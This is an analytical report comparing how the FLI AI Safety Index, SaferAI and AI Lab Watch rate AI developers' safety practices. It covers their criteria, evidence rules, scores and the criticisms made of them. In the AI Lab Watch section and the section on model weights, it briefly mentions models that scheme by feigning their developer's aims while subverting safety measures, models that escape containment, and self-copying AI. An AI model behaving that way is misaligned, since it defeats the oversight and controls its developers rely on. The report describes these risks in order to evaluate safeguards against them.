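# How External Ratings of AI Developers' Safety Differ in Method: the FLI AI Safety Index, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

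## The three rating schemes and what they set out to do

An external safety rating is an outsider's published judgement of how well an AI company guards against harm from the systems it builds. Three such schemes have covered many of the same developers since 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, gives percentages. AI Lab Watch was a website where Zach Stein-Perlman alone kept a scorecard until September 2025.

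All three schemes focus on severe risks, such as AI help in making a biological weapon or the loss of human control over an AI system, though FLI also grades companies on more everyday harms. A company ranked second in one scheme can rank third or fourth in another, mostly because the raters use different methods.

### Why outsiders grade AI companies

When these schemes began, no government inspected all AI developers and published the results. Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, covered SaferAI's first ratings just after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to regulate the industry. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that the ratings were meant "to fill a hole" while governments were not doing such assessments themselves.

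Before these three schemes, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored companies' published safety policies against 42 practices in 2023. Anthropic got 82%, Microsoft 75% and Amazon 58%. No developer has scored close to these marks in SaferAI's later and much stricter ratings.

The law has changed since then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's main account of its method and results, describes two sets of rules. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must supply their safety policies to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy, although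 nobody yet knows what a court would treat as a violation. Neither requirement produces public ratings that compare companies, so the gap Campos described in 2024 has narrowed but remains.

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why a nonprofit's grades could have an effect despite having no legal force. They cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also argue that if one company has committed to outside audits, its rivals will struggle to claim that such a commitment is impractical. To quantify this, they calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision found in any developer's policy on every criterion. It comes to 51%, almost three times the median score of 18%. They also expect regulators, investors, campaigners and firms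 that build products on the developers' models to use the assessments.

The feasibility argument is the stronger of the two, because anyone can check it against the published policies. There is less evidence that ratings influence companies. FLI sends a questionnaire to every developer it grades, and Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, counted the responses from five companies as progress on transparency. In 2026, five companies again responded, out of nine, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition. Some companies therefore care enough about the index to fill in a long form, but it is harder to establish whether any of them has changed a safety practice to get a better grade.

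### The two documents that raters read most

Much of the raters' material comes from the companies themselves, in two main kinds of document.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the first of these policies to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the same date for version 1.0.

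A typical framework centres on a conditional promise. The company picks out a capability that would worry it, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and commits to testing for it. It also sets out the protections that must be in place once a model reaches that point. If the protections are not ready, the company stops until they are. Anthropic's first policy worked this way, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The policy defined capability levels, tied them to required protections called AI Safety Levels, and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. It also committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly.

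Companies wrote these policies voluntarily and can rewrite them. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, and FLI has since called on the company to reverse what it regards as a retreat from its commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that FLI's reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The policies that a rater grades may therefore change between one edition and the next.

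A system card, also called a model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model. It describes what the model can do, which safety tests the company ran and what safeguards it put in place. The framework, by contrast, is a standing policy for all the company's most capable models. If a company has promised to test for biological risk before release, an outsider would look for the result in the model's system card.

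Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised Anthropic to add reasoning to its model cards that links each test to a specific risk, with the limitations stated. This suggests that the raters want model cards to explain what the test results prove as well as report them.

### FLI's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its goal is to reduce large-scale risks and steer transformative technologies to benefit humanity. It is openly a campaigning body, and its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and invites visitors to take action. When the latest grades came out, Axios quoted FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". FLI selects a panel of outside experts, who assign the grades.

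Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) presents the index as a twice-yearly, independent assessment of how responsibly the leading companies develop and deploy advanced systems, usable by both specialists and general readers. FLI also wants the companies to act on the results, so it publishes advice to each of them. Some of this advice is easy to follow, such as the July 2025 suggestion that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had already done. Other advice would take much more work. The web page of the 2026 edition, also titled Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), advises xAI to build a substantial safety team, though it lists this among ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort".

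FLI has published four editions of the index. It dates the first to November 2024, when a panel of seven experts graded six companies. The second followed in July 2025. The third, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and covered eight companies. The fourth came out in July 2026 and covered nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. No Winter 2026 edition had appeared by early October 2026.

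FLI chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, which it checks on a public leaderboard called Arena, and by whether they are still investing in new ones. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI chose companies for 2026, but FLI used its discretion to keep it for one more edition because of its continued research.

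Each company receives a letter grade in each of six domains and an overall letter grade with a corresponding numerical score. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

### SaferAI's risk management ratings

SaferAI has a background in technical standards. According to a project report on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, the organisation has worked on the EU's Code of Practice, with an AI safety consortium of the American standards agency NIST, and on the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers. Campos is a technical expert at international and European standards bodies, as his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, records. This background shaped the ratings, in which SaferAI asks of AI companies roughly what a safety engineer would ask of an airline or a nuclear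 plant: what could go wrong, how much risk the company will accept, what it does to stay below that level, and who checks.

SaferAI says it aims to make frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) safer through better risk management, and to make the private companies that shape the technology more accountable. The statement appears in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* The aim overlaps with FLI's but is narrower, since SaferAI does not set out to judge a company's conduct as a whole.

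The first ratings, in October 2024, covered six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate", and xAI came last with 0. SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak". TIME reported that at that stage the researchers looked at the companies' efforts to find flaws in their own models and their strategies for anticipating and reducing risk.

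By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to rating the companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, each scored as a percentage. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained that 0% on a criterion means the framework does not mention the principle at all, and 100% means the company has carried it out in an exemplary way.

The paper by Stelling and colleagues followed in December 2025 and was revised in 2026. It extends the exercise to the twelve companies that had published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues score each company on each criterion and give supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Companies and sceptics can look up and dispute each of the 780 judgements. Anthropic has the highest total at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for business, has the lowest at 8%.

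SaferAI's paper scores safety frameworks, and Mistral, which SaferAI rated in 2024, is not among the twelve companies covered because it has none. The paper does include Cohere and the chipmaker Nvidia, which FLI does not grade. Only five companies appear in both the paper and FLI's latest edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The last places in the two schemes are not directly comparable, because FLI ranks Mistral last among developers it picked chiefly for capability, while SaferAI ranks Cohere last among companies that had at least written a policy.

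SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores given here are those of the paper.

### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 and rebuilt it in May 2025. He had no funding or panel of reviewers for it. The site listed what he thought an AI company should do to prevent catastrophe, and scored the leading developers against that list in seven categories. He also ran a companion site, AI Safety Claims. FLI describes the two sites as detailed, technical evaluations of how leading companies work to avert catastrophic risks, and credits them as an inspiration for its own index.

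He last updated AI Safety Claims on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025. The scorecard therefore omits everything companies have done since, including Anthropic's rewrite of its framework.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research as evidence in one of the six domains of its index, adding newer papers and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover. The domain on safety frameworks follows SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though FLI's own reviewers do the scoring. If FLI and SaferAI both find a company's framework inadequate, those findings are therefore not wholly independent.

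### The latest results

| Scheme | Date of latest scores | Companies | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | July 2026, on evidence up to 3 June 2026 | 9 | Anthropic first with C+ (2.66); Mistral last with F (0.33) |
| SaferAI ratings, Stelling and colleagues | December 2025, revised 2026 | 12 | Anthropic first with 34%; Cohere last with 8%; median 18% |
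| AI Lab Watch | 15 September 2025 | Leading developers only | Percentage scores, not updated since |

These scales are not directly comparable. FLI's top mark is an A+, worth 4.3 points, so Anthropic's 2.66 is about 62% of the maximum, while SaferAI gives the same company 34%. FLI's number is an average of letter grades that experts awarded for a company's conduct across six areas. SaferAI's is a weighted score for the contents of one document, measured against practice in industries that have managed lethal risks for decades. The gap therefore does not mean that FLI considers Anthropic nearly twice as safe as SaferAI does. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI both use percentages, but they apply different lists of demands, so 30% on one has no fixed relation to 30% on the other.

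## What each scheme counts as safety

A company's score depends first on what the rater chose to assess. SaferAI looks for a decision about how much risk the company will accept and a plan for staying below that level. FLI grades responsible conduct more broadly, including how a company's products affect people today and how the company behaves towards legislators. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave credit only for steps that would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

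### SaferAI: keeping risk below a stated limit

SaferAI's criteria come from a proposal for AI risk management that Siméon Campos and colleagues published in 2025. The proposal combines established practice from aviation, nuclear power and banking with what AI companies had begun to do. Stelling and colleagues turned it into 65 criteria, which they apply to each company's safety framework.

Under this approach, a company first works out how its models could cause severe harm. It then sets a risk tolerance, which is the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. Nobody can measure that risk directly before a model's release, so the company chooses a measurable stand-in, called a key risk indicator. It also sets a standard for its protections, called a key control indicator. Once a model crosses the risk threshold, the company must meet the control threshold or pause, much like the conditional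 promise in a typical framework.

Suppose a company will accept a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. It might test how much the model helps novices with laboratory work, and decide that above a certain score its filters must stop 99.9% of attempts to get such help. It would also need a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an attack could happen, to show why filtering at that rate above that score would keep the yearly chance below one in 10,000.

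When SaferAI launched its first ratings in 2024, it called risk tolerance and its analysis the most important part of the method. It argued that a company that sets a capability threshold has already chosen a risk tolerance, whether it realises this or not. SaferAI illustrated this with a type of conversation its staff often had. One person says a level of protection is too weak because a scenario that could kill more than a million people remains quite likely. The other puts the chance at 5% and considers that acceptable. The second person has accepted at least 50,000 expected deaths, but an outsider who saw only the capability threshold would not know this.

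One objection is that nobody can estimate such probabilities well. SaferAI replied that the nuclear industry's early estimates were also poor, but that producing them forced experts to publish their methods and improve them under outside criticism. That is a good argument for starting to make estimates, though SaferAI conceded that little public literature covered how to map AI capabilities to risks. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned from accidents, while an AI accident might be irreversible. All twelve companies they assessed scored 0% on stating a tolerance entirely in numbers.

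Borrowing practices from other industries works better for governance, because an AI company can copy another industry's audit committee without first solving a scientific problem. SaferAI left internal governance out of its 2024 ratings, partly because good governance improves everything else a company does, so rating it separately might count it twice. Governance now accounts for 20 of SaferAI's 65 criteria.

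| Dimension | Group | Criteria | What SaferAI looks for in a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification (9) | Known risks | 2 | Coverage of the main risks in the literature; reasons for leaving any out |
| | Unknown risks | 2 | Open-ended searches for new dangers before release, by staff and by outsiders |
| | Risk modelling | 5 | Published risk models; a precise method; updates from the searches for new dangers; ranking by severity and probability; outside review |
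| Risk analysis and evaluation (15) | Risk tolerance | 5 | A tolerance in words, partly in numbers, and wholly in numbers; input from the public or regulators; reasons for accepting more risk than other industries |
| | Thresholds | 10 | Risk indicators in words, in numbers, and for changes in the outside world; five matching standards for protections; evidence that each pair keeps risk below the tolerance; a rule for pausing |
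| Risk treatment (21) | Protections | 9 | For security and for safeguards against misuse: precise measures, proof that they suffice, outside verification. For misaligned models: a plan, evidence, stated assumptions |
| | Monitoring | 12 | Five criteria on testing capabilities, three on testing protections, two on sharing results and leaving outside evaluators free to report, two on risks that appear after release |
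| Risk governance (20) | Decisions | 4 | Named risk owners; a management risk committee; rules for go/no-go decisions; escalation procedures |
| | Advice and challenge | 6 | An executive risk officer; an advisory committee; risk tracking; people who can challenge management; reporting to the board; a central risk team |
| | Audit | 2 | Internal audit; external audit |
| | Oversight | 2 | A board committee; a further body outside the board |
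| | Culture | 3 | Commitment from the top; a strong risk culture; protection for staff who speak up |
| | Transparency | 3 | Disclosure of risks; disclosure of governance structure; information sharing with peers and governments |

### FLI: responsible conduct in six domains

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) groups its 37 indicators into six domains of responsible development, without a single definition of risk behind them. FLI says the domains echo the EU's Code of Practice and the G7's reporting scheme. It also assesses companies' plans for existential risk, which it added because neither explicitly addresses such plans and leading researchers consider them urgent. A company can therefore earn credit both for watermarking AI-generated images and for having a strategy to control systems more capable than people.

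FLI's Risk Assessment domain covers the tests companies have run on their current flagship models and excludes stated commitments. Current Harms covers how models behave and what damage they have done. For Safety Frameworks, FLI condenses SaferAI's four dimensions into four indicators. Existential Safety covers strategy, research, and the controls a company places on models it uses internally. Three of the four indicators in Governance and Accountability concern whistleblowing. FLI describes this domain in the same words its grading sheets use for Information Sharing, so the indicators are a better guide to what the domain covers.

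FLI added two indicators in 2026, both under Current Harms. One covers serious incidents and how the company responded to them. The other covers military work, such as AI for targeting, surveillance or battlefield decisions, and the policies that govern it. FLI included military work because these systems contribute to decisions about life and death. Critics could reasonably call supplying militaries a question of ethics or foreign policy, since a weapon that works as intended is not a safety failure in the engineering sense. FLI's reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were also pursuing defence partnerships.

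### AI Lab Watch: preventing existential catastrophe

Stein-Perlman opened his description of AI Lab Watch by saying that he was worried about future powerful AIs causing an existential catastrophe. By July 2025 his rebuilt scorecard had these seven categories:

- **Risk assessment:** testing whether models have dangerous capabilities, and preparing to check whether they would behave well when the stakes are high.
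- **Scheming risk prevention:** preparing for models that pretend to share their developer's aims while subverting safety measures to gain power. This includes catching such models during use inside the company.
- **Boosting safety research:** doing and publishing research on extreme risks, and giving outside researchers deep access to models and mentoring.
- **Misuse prevention:** preparing to stop catastrophic misuse of models that customers reach through the company's own servers.
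- **Preparation for extreme security:** protecting models and code from the most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research.
- **Risk information sharing:** telling others about incidents, risks and capabilities, while keeping some capabilities research private.
- **Planning:** being ready for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon and for safety to prove difficult.

Four of these categories (scheming, misuse, security and planning) concern preparation for models more dangerous than those of 2025, so good behaviour by a present-day chatbot earned very little. Stein-Perlman gave no company more than 8% on scheming. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored between 2% and 8%, although all three had published a good deal of safety research and did much better in the category for it. He said the list was not exhaustive, and that he endorsed its words more than its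 numbers.

### Promises, practice, results and positions

The items in all three schemes fall into four kinds. Written promises are policies, charters and signed codes that set out what a company will do. Reported practice is what the company has done, according to the company or others. Measured results are test scores and recorded harm. Public positions are what a company or its leaders say about the dangers of AI and how governments should respond.

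Sorted this way, FLI's 37 indicators consist of 11 written promises, 18 reported practices, 5 measured results and 3 public positions. FLI does not use these categories, and the sorting below involves some judgement.

| FLI domain | Written promises (11) | Reported practice (18) | Measured results (5) | Public positions (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | | Dangerous capability evaluations; elicitation (how testers draw out a model's full ability); human uplift trials; independent review of evaluations; external testing before release; bug bounties | | |
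| Current Harms | | Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; military use | HELM Safety; HELM AIR; TrustLLM; Center for AI Safety benchmarks; major incidents and response | |
| Safety Frameworks | One indicator for each of SaferAI's four dimensions | | | |
| Existential Safety | Strategy for existential risk | Controls on models used in-house; published safety research; help for outside researchers | | |
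| Governance and Accountability | Company structure and mandate; whistleblowing policy transparency; whistleblowing policy quality | Reporting culture and track record | | |
| Information Sharing | EU Code of Practice; Seoul commitments; incident reporting and government notification | System prompts; behaviour specifications; G7 reporting; response to FLI's survey | | Superintelligence Statement; extreme-risk communication; policy engagement |

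Incident reporting is the hardest indicator to classify as a measure of commitments or of track record, because FLI looks at both. OpenAI told FLI that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, but FLI lists nine reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and February 2026 on malicious uses of its models. OpenAI would therefore score well if only its track record counted, but close to zero if only its commitments did.

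Company structure could also count as a practice, since a trust that already appoints directors is more than a promise. The openness of a whistleblowing system could too. Counting these two indicators and incident reporting as practices would leave 8 promises and 21 practices. A published behaviour specification could count as a promise instead, because it describes how a company intends its model to act. The major incidents indicator covers the company's response as well as the harm, so a strict count of measured results would include only the four benchmark indicators. Under any of these choices, at most about one in seven indicators is a measured result.

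All 65 of SaferAI's criteria belong under written promises, because Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' safety frameworks. Some criteria sound like practice, such as having a strong culture of speaking up, but a company earns the points by describing whistleblowing procedures in its framework. Others require evidence, for instance that security measures are sufficient, and the same document must supply it. (Whether such scores reward paperwork is a separate question, taken up later.)

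AI Lab Watch's categories mostly cover practice, and planning is the closest to a written promise. The three preparation categories, for scheming, misuse and security, are harder to classify because a company can prepare partly by writing a plan. When Stein-Perlman launched the site in 2024, one reader raised this problem, arguing that companies should have to demonstrate real security to earn security points, but he could not think of a fully convincing demonstration. The scorecard has no category for benchmark results or public positions, and FLI is the only one of the three raters that includes either.

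### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Campos and colleagues treat protecting the weights as "containment", which covers theft by outsiders and escape by the model. Five of SaferAI's criteria deal with containment directly. Two cover the security standard a company must meet, and three cover its measures, the proof that they suffice and outside verification. Amazon scored 90% for defining its measures precisely, and xAI scored 0%. Stelling and colleagues marked Anthropic down because it had narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand, a week before it released a model that required that level of security.

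Stein-Perlman gave security a whole category and set a far higher standard. He wanted companies to be ready for top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3%, and the other five companies 0%.

FLI has no indicator for how well companies protect their model weights. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on this, and FLI says it therefore looks at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. This is a poor substitute, because a company might test carefully whether its model can break into other people's computers while leaving its own computers poorly defended. Security still affects FLI's grades through the domain on safety frameworks, where reviewers praised Google DeepMind for matching security levels to risks.

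The other two raters share FLI's difficulty. SaferAI can compare what companies promise about security, and Stein-Perlman could record that almost no company had shown enough evidence of it, but neither could inspect the defences.

### Releasing open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Researchers and small companies benefit, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. None of the three current schemes has an item devoted to this practice, though one might expect raters who care about severe misuse to have a firm view on it.

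None of SaferAI's 65 criteria is about open release, but its method implies that a company can publish a model's weights without losing points until the model crosses a threshold that requires strong containment. Publishing the weights after that would break the containment. A reader of SaferAI's 2024 announcement thought that the focus on leading companies missed much of the danger. He expected the risk from the open-source community to grow faster than the risk from any responsible company, and he saw Meta's contribution to that community's progress as a major risk. SaferAI does rate companies on monitoring changes in the outside world, but this covers how they react to what others release, and they lose no points for the progress their own releases make possible.

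FLI comes closest to addressing open release with its indicator on fine-tuning, which is further training that users can use to remove a model's safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can screen this training on its own servers, but one that publishes them has to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning on other people's machines, which is much harder. Open release can therefore lower a company's score on FLI's index without FLI taking a position on whether open release is wrong.

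AI Lab Watch's rebuilt misuse category applies to models that a company offers through its own servers. The 2024 version was much broader, and its treatment of open release drew some of the sharpest criticism at launch.

### Harm to present users

Only FLI grades harm to people who use chatbots today. Its reviewers gave xAI an F for Current Harms, citing reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. They also considered lawsuits that link OpenAI's and Google's products to suicides, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety.

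These events have almost no effect on ratings in the other two schemes. For chatbots, SaferAI expects a framework to cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. A chatbot that encourages self-harm might fit under manipulation, but SaferAI gives points for having a policy on the subject and doesn't deduct any when a user dies. It gave xAI 22% on risk identification, the same as Google DeepMind, partly because xAI's framework includes concrete threat scenarios. AI Lab Watch's misuse category covers only catastrophic harm.

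One can defend the narrower lists because regulators and courts already deal with dangerous products, while few institutions prepare for catastrophe. But one of FLI's reviewers called the industry's focus on a few dangerous capabilities "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Present harm is also evidence about the future, since there is little reason to trust a company with a more powerful system if it cannot control a chatbot's conversations with teenagers.

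However, one reviewer described FLI's harm domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and FLI agrees that it probably understates the problem. Benchmarks do not measure users' loss of independent judgement or effects on schools and the environment, so FLI treats a good score as a minimum.

### The Superintelligence Statement as an indicator

FLI now counts endorsement of an open letter it organised as one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing. The letter, which researchers, policymakers and faith leaders signed in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

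FLI argues that a signature publicly commits people to restraint and puts global safety ahead of competition, especially when a company's leaders sign. Leaders' views do matter, because companies lobby on the laws that will bind them. But a developer could believe that a ban would fail, or would let a less careful rival take the lead, and still test its models thoroughly. The indicator gives that developer no credit for its reasons. FLI is also rewarding companies for agreeing with its own campaign, which makes the index less credible as an impartial measure of conduct.

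The list of signatories makes the indicator look even weaker as a measure of safety. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but no corporate leader at any of the three. The only chief executive to sign was Peng Zhang of Z.ai, which has no published safety framework and received an F for Existential Safety from FLI's reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. FLI objects that these offers depend on rivals in several countries stopping too, but unlike the few staff signatures, they come from the companies or their leaders.

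The indicator probably distorts the grades only slightly. Z.ai got a D for Information Sharing despite its chief executive's signature, while Anthropic got a B+ without one. FLI could drop the indicator and lose little, because it already grades how openly leaders discuss extreme risks and how companies respond to proposed safety laws.

### The criticism of AI Lab Watch at its launch

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the fullest criticism of AI Lab Watch in 2024, commenting as "Dan H" on Stein-Perlman's launch announcement. He called the scorecard "a little too quirky and not ecumenical enough" to put social pressure on companies. He thought it was presented as a guide to extreme risks in general but concentrated on AI systems that escape human control. He wanted Stein-Perlman to state that focus openly, and complained that biological risk got too little attention.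 He also found no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, both of which SaferAI now includes.

Hendrycks objected that the deployment category penalised companies for releasing open weights, though it was unclear that this was harmful. He noted that Meta had withheld some image and video models over fears of deepfakes, which suggested that it weighed harms and benefits. A reader who had advised Stein-Perlman before the launch first thought Hendrycks had misread the site, then agreed with him. The main criterion let a company publish weights if it had a risk assessment that could lead it to withhold them. But other criteria required measures such as checking customers' identities, which nobody can reliably impose on people who download a model. Stein-Perlman accepted that this part was flawed, though he did not think fixing it would change any company's score.

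Hendrycks also wanted to score companies on how they behave towards legislation. His organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and had found some companies much more hostile to it than others. He thought this criterion might separate good companies from bad ones better than most of the existing criteria. His organisation's sponsorship had let him see the lobbying first-hand, but it also gave him a stake in counting opposition to the bill against a company. Stein-Perlman replied that if someone produced a good account of companies' policy advocacy, he would link to it and perhaps defer to it.

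The rebuilt AI Lab Watch of 2025 met some of these objections. It had a category named for scheming, and its front page stated Stein-Perlman's worry about existential catastrophe, so readers could see its focus. The misuse category no longer covered open release and applied only once models could enable catastrophic harm. But Stein-Perlman added no category for conduct on legislation and dropped the separate one for internal governance, which made the scorecard, if anything, narrower. Of the three schemes, only FLI's index grades companies on legislation. Its reviewers marked OpenAI down for opposing California's later law, SB 53, and for its shifting position on a bill in Illinois.

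## What evidence is admitted, and how silence is scored

All three raters depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. SaferAI reads one document per company, while FLI reads almost anything relevant it can find and also sends the companies questions. For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman used whatever was public.

| Rater | Evidence it admits | What happens when information is missing |
|---|---|---|
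| SaferAI, since 2025 | The company's safety framework | 0% on that criterion |
| FLI | Company documents, interviews and testimony, outside benchmarks, journalism, answers to a survey | No fixed rule; each reviewer decides |
| AI Lab Watch | Any public information, plus corrections from companies | Little or no credit |

### Why SaferAI reads only safety frameworks

For its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, which introduced those ratings, presented them as a test of how well developers had implemented risk management. Since 2025 SaferAI has read frameworks alone. (The change makes the early scores hard to compare with the later ones.)

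Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. They argue first that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card or paper may describe something the company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended searches for unknown dangers in its models. If its current framework does not mention such searches, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still does them.

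That worry is fair for an old research paper, but it is a weaker reason to ignore system cards, because a company that reports the same test for several models in a row has given good evidence of a lasting practice. Frameworks can be short-lived too. Anthropic's changelog dates version 2.2 of its policy to 14 May 2025 and version 3.0 to 24 February 2026, so the version SaferAI graded was current for just over nine months.

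The second reason is fairness, since large companies publish far more than small ones and would benefit if raters gave credit for every paper. Reading only frameworks reduces this advantage, but a company with a large policy staff can still write a longer framework. SaferAI's researchers read a little over 100 pages for all twelve companies, while Meta's latest framework alone has at least 38 pages, since the Future of Life Institute cites page 38. Published safety research also helps other developers, which is why Stein-Perlman gave it its own category.

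The third reason, that system cards vary in depth even within one company, is the most convincing. A rater who used them would repeatedly have to decide whether a company with a thin card had done little or just written little. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* gives an example. OpenAI and Anthropic had published reasonable outlines of their safeguards against biological misuse, with decent evidence that these worked. Google DeepMind also used classifiers (automatic filters) to block bad outputs, but its report didn't mention them and disclosed almost nothing else about its safeguards. Anyone who relied on that report would have underrated the company's protections.

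However, a rater who ignores system cards also misses real differences between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders something to check, but SaferAI gives the companies no credit for it. Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation and say they chose rigour over scope. FLI made almost the opposite choice in its Risk Assessment domain, where it leaves out promises.

SaferAI's rule can exclude a company's second framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI graded only the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. FLI used both. According to FLI's summary, the compliance framework defines large-scale harm partly in numbers, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident, and covers cyberattacks, for which the scaling policy sets no capability threshold. SaferAI grades companies partly on which risks they cover, so a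 developer that splits its commitments between two documents may lose marks it would have earned by combining them.

### FLI's sources and its survey

FLI's staff gather the evidence and arrange it by company and indicator for the reviewers. They prefer the companies' own documents to secondhand accounts, but FLI credits investigative journalists with revealing undisclosed practices. SaferAI has no such check on what companies say about themselves.

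News coverage is uneven, though, and not all of it concerns AI safety. FLI's evidence on whistleblowing at Google includes a British sales employee's claim that the company retaliated after she reported a manager who boasted to clients about his private life. FLI also records that a judge dismissed her claims.

FLI emailed 35 questions to the nine companies on 20 April 2026 to fill gaps in the public record. By FLI's count, 16 were about whistleblowing, nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams, six about outside testing before release, and three about models used inside the company, although these add up to only 34. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. FLI publishes the answers in full, so outsiders can check them against what the companies have said elsewhere.

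The survey is most useful where a company has a policy it has not published. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta gave FLI details through the survey or had published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. FLI scored these four companies between 6 and 10 on protections specific to AI safety. The other five scored 0, including Z.ai, which had answered the survey.

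In 2026 FLI also asked about companies' financial and commercial ties to the outsiders who test their models. The answers matter because a company may call a test external even when it has paid the testers and can control what they publish.

A company that discloses more can also draw more criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, and it indicated that the testing had finished only after broad use by its own staff. FLI then advised OpenAI to assess risks before broad internal use. Other companies may also finish testing that late, but FLI could not give them the same advice without knowing about it. FLI still judged OpenAI the leader in Risk Assessment.

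Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. A company that answers can benefit twice, once for taking part and again wherever its answers improve another grade. The benefit from taking part is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, which FLI does not require, raising this one from the lowest mark to the highest would add about 0.07 to an overall score out of 4.3. Z.ai answered and got a D in the domain, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did not answer.

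The indicator measures a kind of openness, but a company might disclose a great deal to the public or a regulator and still prefer not to fill in a form for a campaigning organisation. FLI could use the answers as evidence without also giving companies credit for sending them.

### How each rater treats silence

SaferAI has the clearest rule. A company gets 0% for anything its framework does not mention and 10% for a bare acknowledgement. A company that openly declines to cover a risk may score little higher than one that does not mention it. Cohere explained that it leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that copy themselves, because research on how they might cause harm is still immature. Stelling and colleagues gave it no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions. They may have found the explanation poor, but it gives readers more information than leaving the risks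 unmentioned would.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices could score below one with weaker practices but clearer documents. They respond that they chose criteria for things companies ought to document publicly. They also accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but argue that frameworks exist partly to create this kind of accountability.

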